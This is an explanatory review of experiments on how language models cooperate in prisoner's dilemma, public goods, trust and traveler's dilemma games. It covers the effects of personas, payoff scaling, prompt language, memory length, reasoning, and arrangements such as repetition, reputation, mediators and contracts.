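In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a role before a six-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of $7, $5, $3 and $0. They wrote three roles for each of four attitudes. The competitive roles included a ruthless equities trader, and the altruistic roles included a selfless philanthropist. Three neutral prompts served as a control.

The researchers combined each of the fifteen prompts with 30 random sets of incidental details, such as capital letters, option labels and the partner's pronoun, to create 450 simulated participants. They ran each participant on three versions of the model from 2023, against partners that always defected, always cooperated, played tit-for-tat or played suspicious tit-for-tat.

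| Attitude | Average cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% |
| Cooperative | 62% |
| Control | 56% |
| Selfish | 41% |
| Competitive | 34% |

The roles moved cooperation in the expected direction, but the results for particular partners show where they failed:

- Cooperative participants cooperated more with partners that opened with cooperation. They did not clearly distinguish always-defect from suspicious tit-for-tat, although only the latter rewards a cooperative move.
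- Altruistic participants were supposed to cooperate with everyone. The two older versions of the model cooperated less with partners that defected, while the November 2023 version cooperated in at least 75% of rounds whatever the partner did. Against always-defect, that leaves at most $4.50 of the $18 that constant defection earns.
- Selfish participants were supposed to defect throughout. In the older versions, they cooperated more with cooperative partners. In the November version, the partner made no clear difference.

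The selfish role's failure could benefit the player. Over these six rounds, constant defection against tit-for-tat or grim trigger earns $22, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns $32. A principal who wants high earnings may therefore get less from an agent that follows an instruction to be selfish too literally.

The roles had a clearer effect in a second game, in which the model alone decided how much money to give its partner. Models in the selfish and competitive roles gave almost nothing, while those in the cooperative and altruistic roles usually shared. The partner makes no moves in that game, so the model only has to apply its role to one choice. In the repeated game, it also has to decide how someone in that role would respond to each defection.

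The incidental details mattered too. According to Phelps and Russell's statistical model, a participant one standard deviation more cooperative than the typical one would cooperate about 73% of the time when the typical one would cooperate half the time. Participants within a group had the same attitude, so this spread comes from the random details and the exact wording of the role. About a tenth of the games produced no usable result, because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer.

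### The size of the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changes the units and leaves the game as it was. If λ is that number, it cancels out of the threshold for cooperation under grim trigger:

(λT − λR) / (λT − λP) = (T − R) / (T − P).

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of scaling the payoffs, which theory predicts is exactly zero. For most experiments on wording, theory makes no such prediction, so a change in play could be an error or a sensible response.

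Han and colleagues presented the prisoner's dilemma as a ten-round police interrogation and told the models to minimise their penalties. The original penalties were 0 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating against a defector. They multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Five commercial models each played against copies of themselves in five languages, and each copy received one extra line describing it as cooperative or selfish. They ran 10,000 matches in total.

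In the table, the persona effect is the cooperation rate of "cooperative" players minus that of "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation across the ten scales | Persona effect, penalties of 1 or less | Persona effect, larger penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
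| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Every model played differently when the units changed. Grok 4.20 was the least cooperative of the five models at one scale and the most cooperative at another. A ranking of these models by cooperation would therefore depend on the choice of scale, which should make no difference.

The largest changes occurred among the smaller payoffs. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process decimals below one differently because such payoffs are rare in text. Alternatively, the models may give some weight to the story and persona, which stay the same while the penalties shrink, and this could change their choices. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

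The persona results are stranger than those of Phelps and Russell. When every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish. Qwen3 and Grok did so with larger penalties too. The interrogation story may partly explain this, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who helps the police, which in this game would mean defecting on the other suspect. Han and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would not account for why Claude and Gemini showed this pattern only when the penalties were smaller.

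All five models also tended to repeat their own last move more than they responded to their partner's, so wording that changes the opening move could influence much of the match.

### The language of the prompt

Han and colleagues took their prompts from *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), a program for running the same game with different models, languages and personas. Buscemi and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in February 2025. They machine-translated the English instructions into French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese, and native speakers corrected the translations. The results varied with both the language and the model.

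They also compared three sets of penalties, which changed the game itself. The penalties for mutual cooperation and mutual defection were 2 and 6 in the conventional version, 5 and 8 in the harsh one, and 2 and 8 in the mild one. The grim-trigger thresholds are 0.33, 0.63 and 0.25 respectively, so a sensible player might well cooperate less in the harsh version. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) later added a tool to FAIRGAME that scales all the payoffs together, and Han and colleagues then tested this scaling with newer models and more languages.

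A flaw in the Arabic and Chinese prompts used by Han and colleagues limits comparisons between languages. The prompts list penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. A model that treated the numbers as rewards would do better by cooperating whatever the other player did, getting 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. A high cooperation rate in Arabic or Chinese could therefore come from this instruction rather than from the language.

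The flaw is the same at every payoff scale, so comparing scales within one language is safer. For each model, changing the scale had about twice as large an effect in some languages as in others, and four of the five models were most sensitive to it in English. The models did not all cooperate most in the same language. A company that tests an agent in English can't assume the results will hold when it uses the agent in Vietnamese.

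### Why some studies find stable play

Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not cooperate again after a single defection, even under different letters, currencies and cover stories. That finding may be compatible with these large shifts, because the study's rewordings kept neutral option names and did not rescale the payoffs. The study also measured only this one behaviour across the rewordings, so GPT-4's opening move and its play against other opponents may be less stable.

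How stable a model's play is also depends on which part of the prompt changes. Changing the payoff scale moved Qwen3's cooperation rate by less than ten percentage points, but changing the persona moved it by 68 points or more. Llama 3 70B cooperated in every round when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos removed the game's name and rescaled its payoffs, but in only about half of the rounds when they renamed the options. Testing only one of these changes could therefore make the same model look either stable or highly sensitive.

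Averaging across models can also hide the effect. In Han and colleagues' experiment, the five models' combined cooperation rate varied by 15 percentage points across the scales, less than the individual rates of GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini and Grok did. Some models became more cooperative where others became less so, and the changes partly cancelled out.

Training may reduce this sensitivity. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* reports on models fine-tuned on freshly generated payoff tables, so they could not memorise the answers. After this training, reordering the options, or adding to or multiplying all the payoffs, changed their answers only slightly, with errors below 0.06. The models learned to solve payoff tables, a narrower task than playing a repeated game described in ordinary language.

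A cooperation rate measured with one prompt therefore reflects both the model and the prompt. The same is true of the differences in style between companies' models reported in 2025, since Payne and Alloui-Cros used one payoff table and the same instructions for every model. Anyone choosing an agent would need to test it with the contract terms, currency and language it will be used with. Multiplying all the amounts by ten is an easy extra check, because it should not change the agent's choices.

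An opponent may also control some of the wording. Lorè and Heydari warn that an opponent could choose a framing strategically and that a model might not notice. For example, a supplier could describe a price negotiation as a favour between friends, and GPT-4 cooperated in the friends setting regardless of the payoffs.

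## Do more reasoning and longer memory help or harm cooperation?

In theory, memory and foresight both help cooperation. A player needs memory to reward or punish its partner, and foresight to give up a gain now for a larger one later. Tit-for-tat requires remembering only one round, but a longer record shouldn't hurt a player, since the player can ignore the older rounds.

In experiments published since 2025, language models often cooperated less when they could see more of a match's history, and reasoning models often cooperated less than models that answer directly.

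### Histories of up to 80 rounds

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven open-weight models play copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. The prompt gave a 99% chance of another round and told players to maximise their long-run total. Players saw between 0 and 80 of the latest rounds and wrote brief reasoning before each move. The researchers ran each setting three times, using four games:

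- In the prisoner's dilemma, T, R and P were 300, 200 and 100.
- In the public goods game, three players each kept one point or contributed it. The program multiplied contributions by 1.5 and split them equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. If the claims differed, both received the lower one, plus 2 for the lower claimant and minus 2 for the higher. Only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation.
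- In the trust game, mutual cooperation paid 10 each and mutual defection 4 each.

The grim-trigger threshold is at most 0.625 in all four games, so a 99% chance of another round leaves ample room for cooperation.

Letting models see one past round raised cooperation, as theory predicts. Google's Gemma 3 12B cooperated in 2.7% of prisoner's dilemma rounds with no history and in all of them with one round visible. But as the history grew from two rounds to 80, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten. The table gives cooperation rates and average points per player per round.

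| Model and game | Cooperation, 2 rounds visible | Cooperation, 80 visible | Points, 2 visible | Points, 80 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 20.6% | 189.07 | 113.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% | 7.3% | 9.78 | 4.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B, trust game | 51.2% | 9.5% | 8.59 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, traveler's dilemma | 88.9% | 8.0% | 4.85 | 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B, trust game | 37.8% | 34.8% | 8.07 | 7.96 |
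| Llama 3.3 70B, prisoner's dilemma | 100% | 100% | 200 | 200 |

The 18 declines vary widely in size. In the trust game, cooperation fell by three percentage points for Mistral 7B and by 85 for GPT-OSS-120B. Yet GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma whenever it could see any history, so the same model can resist the effect in one game and not in another. Much of the decline appeared when only a few past rounds were visible. With five rounds visible, for example, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma had already fallen to 36.2%.

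Cooperation can also fall much more than earnings do. In the traveler's dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder's cooperation rate fell by 81 points but its earnings fell by only 18%, because two players who both claim 4 earn almost as much as two who both claim 5.

Gemma's earnings in the trust game fell by 40%. Under the game's written rules, the payoffs when only one player defects depend on which player it is, but the published earnings fit a symmetric game in which the defector gets 20 and the cooperator gets 2. If those were the payoffs used, the share of rounds in which both copies of Gemma defected rose from about 30% to 83%.

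### Why a longer record lowers cooperation

Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection and the retaliation that follows stay in the prompt for many rounds, making further defection more likely. In one trust-game match where Gemma could see two past rounds, it wrote that it would cooperate to break a run of defections. When it could see 80, it wrote that its partner always defected and that it would keep defecting too. Liu and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways.

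In the trust game, the researchers kept the prompt at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Both copies of the model saw such a record. The last column shows cooperation when players saw two real rounds and nothing else.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds and 78 invented | 2 real rounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
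| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 2.2% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 45.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 36.3% | 28.7% |

Prompt length can't fully explain the effect on cooperation, because cooperation rose while the length stayed the same. But the invented records did more than remove bad memories. They raised cooperation above its level with only two real rounds, probably because they gave each player strong evidence that its partner was trustworthy.

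If a partner has defected in nearly all of the last 80 rounds and will go on doing so, defecting is the best reply, so the test doesn't show that the models reacted unreasonably to the real history. The pair's problem is that neither copy accepts a small loss to find out whether the other would change.

With 80 rounds visible, models cooperated more in 17 of the 28 settings when the researchers asked only for a move, without written reasoning. They cooperated equally in seven settings and less in four. The largest difference was for Llama 3.3 70B in the trust game, where it cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 6.9% of rounds with it.

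Telling models to output only a move didn't reliably remove the effect of memory, though. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still fell from 96.8% to 25.3% as its history grew from two rounds to 80. OpenAI trained the GPT-OSS models to reason before answering, so the instruction may not have stopped them from reasoning.

Removing reasoning did not always help the players either. Without reasoning, Gemma almost never cooperated in the trust game at most history lengths. With two past rounds visible, it earned 4.80 points a round, compared with 8.59 when it reasoned. With 80 visible, it earned 4.01, compared with 5.19 when it reasoned.

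Some models seem to have acted out of habit when they answered without reasoning. Gemma cooperated in 99.9% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it saw no history, even though neither copy of the model could have punished a defection. With reasoning, it defected in that condition, as a self-interested player should, and switched to cooperation once it could see one previous round. In that game, reasoning made Gemma more responsive to whether cooperation could benefit it.

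The time horizon stated in the prompt may also matter. Reasoning before choosing led Llama 3 70B to defect in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's prisoner's dilemma, but the newer Llama 3.3 70B reasoned and still cooperated when Liu and colleagues' prompt stressed the long run. The models and prompts differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In the settings where models kept cooperating, their reasoning also used more forward-looking language. With 80 rounds visible, words about the future and mutual benefit made up 50% of the words counted in those settings and 34% in the others. The rest were words about risk, betrayal and past patterns. This correlation alone doesn't show that forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, because a player whose partner has betrayed it will naturally write about betrayal.

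Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. The figures below are for 80 visible rounds.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3% | 100% |
| Public goods game | 50.3% | 99.9% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% |
| Trust game | 34.8% | 100% |

The effect carried over to three games that weren't in the training data, including the traveler's dilemma, where the cooperative option has a different label. The model is therefore unlikely to have only memorised which label to choose.

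But 98% of the forward-looking reasoning that passed the researchers' filter ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate whatever happens. Comparing it with a model trained on equally cooperative examples without forward-looking reasoning would help show whether the reasoning itself made a difference. The trained model also played only against copies of itself, and cooperating in every round would earn low payoffs against a partner that always defects.

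Longer memory doesn't always lower cooperation. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Llama 2 returned to cooperating when it had a longer memory. Its opponent always defected, so the extra cooperation lowered its score.

### A long memory against a short one

In most of Liu and colleagues' matches, both copies had the same history length. The fall in earnings therefore shows what happens when both sides get a longer memory, but a principal usually controls only one side.

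Liu and colleagues also paired copies of the same model, one that saw the last 80 rounds and one that saw the last two. In the trust game, Gemma's long-memory copy cooperated in 17.7% of rounds and its short-memory copy in 38.0%. The gap was larger for Llama 4 Scout, whose copies cooperated in 4.2% and 32.3% of rounds, respectively. Liu and colleagues call the long-memory copy the "toxic component" because it reduced trust between the two copies.

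The long-memory copy probably came out ahead of its partner, however. In a symmetric two-player game with two moves, the difference between the players' average scores is

(T − S) × (difference in their cooperation rates).

With the payoffs that fit the published earnings, T − S is 18, so Gemma's long-memory copy outscored its partner by about 18 × 0.203 = 3.7 points a round. Its own score must have been between 8.3 and 9.7, compared with an average of 8.59 when both copies saw two rounds. On these figures, giving one agent a long memory could have lowered its score by up to 0.3 points or raised it by up to 1.1, while its partner's score clearly fell.

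### Reasoning in single-round games

The best-known results on reasoning come mostly from one-round games. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o play a public goods game with three other players. Each player either kept 100 points or contributed them to a pool, which the program doubled and split four ways.

GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced its cooperation by 58%. Although the prompt stated no goal, one of the model's five-step reasoning chains ended with an instruction to ensure its self-interest.

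Li and Shirado then compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same company. They ran 100 trials of each game.

| Model without and with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95% and 16% | 96% and 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96% and 3% | 100% and 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3% and 0% | 23% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% and 96% | 99% and 93% |

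Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but by very different amounts. The first three rows compare separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning. Switching reasoning on in a single Claude model lowered cooperation only slightly, but adding reasoning steps to GPT-4o lowered it a lot, so reasoning can have a strong effect within one model too.

The games lasted one round, although the prompt described future interaction as uncertain. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperated gave up 100 points and the partner received 200, so defecting earned 100 points more whatever the partner did. In the public goods game, a contributor got back 50 of its 100 points and lost the other 50 to the rest of the group. The reasoning models chose the move that earned them more points, which left their partners and groups with fewer.

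Li and Shirado ran three more single-round games, in which the model could give up points to punish unfair behaviour. When one player had taken points from another, GPT-4o punished the taker in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. But results varied by company. With reasoning, the DeepSeek and Claude models punished less in one of the three games and more in the other two.

### Repeated public goods games

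Li and Shirado also had groups of four play the public goods game for ten rounds. They didn't tell the players in advance that the game would repeat, and the players never learned how many rounds there would be. Over 100 runs each, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average and all-o1 groups earned 740.

These totals seem to count only the gain from contributing. A group of four players who never contributed would keep 100 points per player in each of ten rounds, or 4,000 points, which is more than either total. If the totals leave out those 4,000 points, the groups finished with about 7,930 and 4,740. That is still a large loss for the o1 groups, but far less than the fivefold difference between the published totals.

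In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than GPT-4o players because they kept their points while the GPT-4o players contributed. The GPT-4o players contributed less as the rounds went on, especially in groups with more o1 players. In groups with two players of each model, overall cooperation started at 57.5% and fell below 50%.

Whether a single o1 player earned more by free-riding than by cooperating depends on how quickly its partners stopped contributing. A player who keeps its points earns 100 plus 50 for each partner who contributes, while a player in a fully cooperative group earns 200. A lone free-rider therefore earns more than it would in a fully cooperative group only if its three partners contribute more than two thirds of the time on average.

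*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with punishment. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds, and each agent received 20 tokens a round to keep or contribute. The program multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split them equally.

In each round, agents first chose between two groups, one of which allowed sanctions. Members of that group could spend one token to give another member one token, or to take three away. Each agent earned 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed fully, and 40 if everyone free-rode. In the table, a free-rider is an agent that contributed five tokens or fewer.

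| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
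| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, which supports Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' main claim. But across the three versions of o3-mini, the average contribution rose and the payoff fell as OpenAI's setting for reasoning effort went from low to high.

Punishment probably explains most of this. Without it, a group's average payoff would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token the average member contributed. GPT-4o earned almost exactly that. For high-effort o3-mini, the formula gives 47.5 tokens, but the agents earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. High contributions therefore don't guarantee high earnings. GPT-4o mini, for example, contributed more than o1-preview but earned less.

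### Opponents that react

Self-play can't show whether an agent's own choices lower its payoff, because both sides change together. Opponents with fixed strategies that react to each move are better for this. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) used four of them in a prisoner's dilemma with the classic payoffs and a known length of 30 rounds.

They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests. Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 were reasoning models.

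Two of the opponents were generous. They always cooperated after the model cooperated, and sometimes cooperated after it defected. The other two were extortionate. They defected in the first round and always defected after the model defected. After the model cooperated, they cooperated often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for it, but defected often enough to earn much more than it did.

Jung and colleagues measured how much more each model cooperated with the generous opponents than with the extortionate ones. The difference was 53 percentage points for Qwen3, 33 for DeepSeek and 2 for Olmo. It was 7 points for Gemma, while Llama cooperated 12 points less with the generous opponents. Llama was also more likely to cooperate after an opponent had exploited it than after mutual cooperation.

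Jung and colleagues conclude that instruction-tuned models are too compliant and easy to exploit, while reasoning models give up cooperation for short-term gain. The opponents' rules are published, so we can calculate what two simple strategies would earn against them in the long run.

| Opponent | Points per round from always cooperating | Points per round from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.91 | 1.00 |
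| Mild extortion | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00 | 2.23 |

Always cooperating earns more than always defecting against all four opponents. Over 30 rounds with the strong extortioner, always cooperating earns about 55 points and always defecting earns 30, even though the extortioner exploits the cooperator and would earn about 113. Retaliation could earn the agent more if the opponent learned from it or if future partners were watching. Neither was true here, so the model that best tells the two kinds of opponent apart doesn't necessarily earn the most.

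Against the generous opponents, dropping cooperation is a mistake, and Qwen3's written reasoning shows how it happened. If p is the chance that the opponent cooperates, cooperating earns 3p points this round and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. The calculation is correct for one round but leaves out the opponent's response. Defecting once against the strong generous opponent gains 2 points, but it cuts the chance that the opponent cooperates in the next round from 100% to 18%. If the model then cooperates, it loses about 2.45 points on average in that round.

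Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, reminding the model that maximising the immediate payoff might not give the highest total. Qwen3's gap between generous and extortionate opponents rose from 53 to 80 points, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. The reminder had little effect on Llama. Qwen3 could therefore take later payoffs into account when prompted to, though the reminder also hints at the answer.

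Reasoning didn't always reduce cooperation in these tests. Jung and colleagues also ran a single-round game in which players saw a stranger's record. The reasoning models responded more strongly to a good reputation than the instruction-tuned models did. When there was no record, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the instruction-tuned models. That comparison rests on only ten trials, and its direction is the opposite of what Li and Shirado found.

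### Are more capable models less cooperative?

The four studies don't support that as a general rule, because they vary how much a model reasons or remembers, which isn't the same as capability. None of them includes a leading commercial model of 2026. Among newer models, cooperation doesn't follow capability in any simple way. In Affonso's tests, the large Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more often than the smaller GPT-5 Mini.

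Defection is the best reply in a single round, but it usually loses an agent points in a long match with a partner that responds to its moves. A low cooperation rate in single-round games therefore doesn't show that the agent would give up points in a long match. The studies also differ in whose losses they report.

| Experiment | Loss to the agent itself | Loss to its partners or group |
|---|---|---|
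| Li and Shirado, single round | None; defecting earned more | Yes |
| Li and Shirado, ten rounds | Clear when all four players were o1; o1 outscored GPT-4o in mixed groups | Yes |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Not separable, since all seven ran the same model | Yes, in the groups with low contributions or costly punishment |
| Liu and colleagues, equal memories | Average loss to each copy, but both sides had changed | Yes |
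| Liu and colleagues, unequal memories | Not shown; the long-memory copy probably outscored its partner | Yes |
| Jung and colleagues, generous opponents | Yes, from dropping cooperation | Yes |

The clearest case of an agent harming itself is therefore a small reasoning model that applied a single-round calculation to a 30-round match. The self-play losses matter to a principal when many firms adopt the same model with the same long memory. Their agents will then often meet copies of themselves, and each firm could lose money even if no single firm would gain by shortening its own agent's memory.

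## Does cooperation pay when many different agents meet and the successful are copied?

A firm can choose its own agent but not the agents it will meet, and the mix of those agents changes as other firms drop the models that earn little. Researchers simulate this by letting different models or strategies play each other and then giving the high scorers a larger share of the population. Cooperative agents take over some of these populations and die out in others.

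### How replicator dynamics works

Under replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population changes according to how its payoff compares with the average. Let xᵢ be the share of strategy i, fᵢ its average payoff against the current population, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. The strategy's share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄.

Suppose half of a population plays tit-for-tat and half always defects, in ten-round matches with the classic payoffs. Two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each and two defectors earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, they earn 9 and 14. If x is the share of tit-for-tat players, the expected payoffs are

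tit-for-tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

always-defect: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x.

When tit-for-tat makes up half the population (x = 0.5), it earns 19.5, always-defect earns 12, and the population average is 15.75. Tit-for-tat's share therefore grows to 0.5 × 19.5 / 15.75, or 62%, in the next generation and 74% in the one after. The two strategies earn the same at x = 1/17, or about 6%. If tit-for-tat starts below that share, always-defect earns more and tit-for-tat dies out.

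In one-round matches, tit-for-tat instead loses share to defectors in the same population. It always cooperates in the first round, so it earns 3x, where x is its share of the population, while defectors earn 1 + 4x. Its share falls from 50% to 33% in one generation.

The formula changes only the shares. No player learns anything, and a strategy that was missing at the start can never appear.

### A test on recent models

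The main test of mixed populations of recent models is CoopEval, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It uses five models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash. There are six entries because Gemini 3 Flash was entered both with and without reasoning.

The models played the same four types of game as in Liu and colleagues' memory experiments: the prisoner's dilemma (with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0), the three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with the other, and at the same time the other decides whether to share the returns.

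The moves had neutral labels such as A0 and A1 in the prompt, and each model's instruction was to "maximize your total points". Every model played every other model and copies of itself, with three repeats of each combination. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

### Four ways to support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues compared a single round of each game with four arrangements that can support cooperation:

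- Repetition: the same players meet again with an 80% chance after each round.
- Reputation: players get new partners every round and see how each partner played in its recent matches. In a fuller version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had played.
- Mediator: a player can hand its move to a program that has announced what it will play for any number of players who do so.
- Contract: the players can sign an agreement that attaches a payment to each move. It takes effect only if all of them sign.

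Games with a mediator or a contract last one round. The models design and vote on the mediators and contracts, and the program picks one of the proposals with the most approvals.

A simple mediator for the prisoner's dilemma plays for anyone who delegates to it. It cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating earns 2 points if the other player also delegates, while playing alone against the mediator earns at most 1. If the other player plays alone, delegating earns the same as defecting. A player therefore never does worse by delegating than by playing alone.

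A contract can make cooperation the better move whatever the other player does. Suppose a defector must pay the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting then earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting earns 1 because the two payments cancel out.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition can sustain cooperation, and that the other three arrangements can too, although the strictest version of the proof requires the fuller record for reputation. The proof doesn't predict which arrangement will work best with real models.

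### How much cooperation each arrangement restored

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. A score of 0% means they earned as much as if everyone had defected, and 100% means they earned as much as if everyone had cooperated. The figures for each game are calculated from the published average payoffs.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
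|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

In the single-round games, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. It scored lower as a result, averaging 0.72 in the prisoner's dilemma, while the others averaged between 1.06 and 1.28. Qwen3 and the version of Gemini without reasoning defected too, so defection was not limited to reasoning models.

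In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, the percentages are also cooperation rates, because each cooperative move adds the same amount to the players' total. But in the trust game, the two players earn 20 points in total if the first invests and 8 if it doesn't, whatever the second does. The 89% for repetition therefore measures how often the first player invested, not how often the second shared.

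Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, but restored only about a third of the gain in the other two games. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 often defected in the first round of those games. Punishment is also harder in the public goods game, because a player that punishes by not contributing hurts both partners, including one that cooperated.

The next table gives each model's own payoff on the same scale, averaged over the four games.

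| Model | Single round | Repetition | Reputation, partner's record | Reputation, fuller record | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 62% | 38% | 27% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 9% | 63% | 28% | 15% | 87% | 106% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 13% | 65% | 20% | 9% | 85% | 114% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 59% | 33% | 28% | 76% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | −13% | 50% | 34% | 26% | 24% | 45% |
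| Qwen3 30B | 9% | 54% | 40% | 32% | 58% | 78% |

The published uncertainty for the repetition scores is 12 to 18 percentage points, so their ranking is unreliable. GPT-4o's low score with a mediator stands out much more clearly.

Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label the reasons the models gave for their moves. Under all four arrangements, the most common reasons included maximising the model's own payoff and choosing an equilibrium strategy. The models cooperated mostly because cooperating served the goal in their prompt.

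### Why changing partners lowered cooperation

When partners changed every round, the average fell from 59% of the possible gain to 32%, or to 23% when players had the fuller record. A player that defects against a stranger will probably meet someone else next, so it loses only if later partners read its record and respond.

A record of the partner's own moves doesn't show whether a defection was exploitation or a justified punishment of another defector. A fuller record does, which should help in theory, but the models cooperated less in all four games when they were given it. They may have struggled to use so much history.

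The models also gave each other little reason to build a good record. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected.

In the public goods game, all the models except the two Gemini versions free-rode in at least half of their first rounds. With the shorter record, the Gemini versions earned about 1.01 points a round, barely above the 1 point everyone gets if nobody contributes. The other models earned between 1.05 and 1.22.

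In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round from 70% to 90% and the number of past rounds the models could see from two to four. With fixed partners, the average stayed between 77% and 86% of the possible gain. With changing partners, the models did best when another round was least likely, although a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable.

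### Why contracts and mediators did better

To use a mediator or contract, an agent only has to recognise that delegating or signing is in its interest. It doesn't have to predict how a partner will behave in later rounds, and one good proposal is enough for the whole group. Of the contracts that models proposed, 94% in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did.

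Mediators did less well than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen3 often failed to delegate, even when delegating was in their interest. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes identified the best move but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable".

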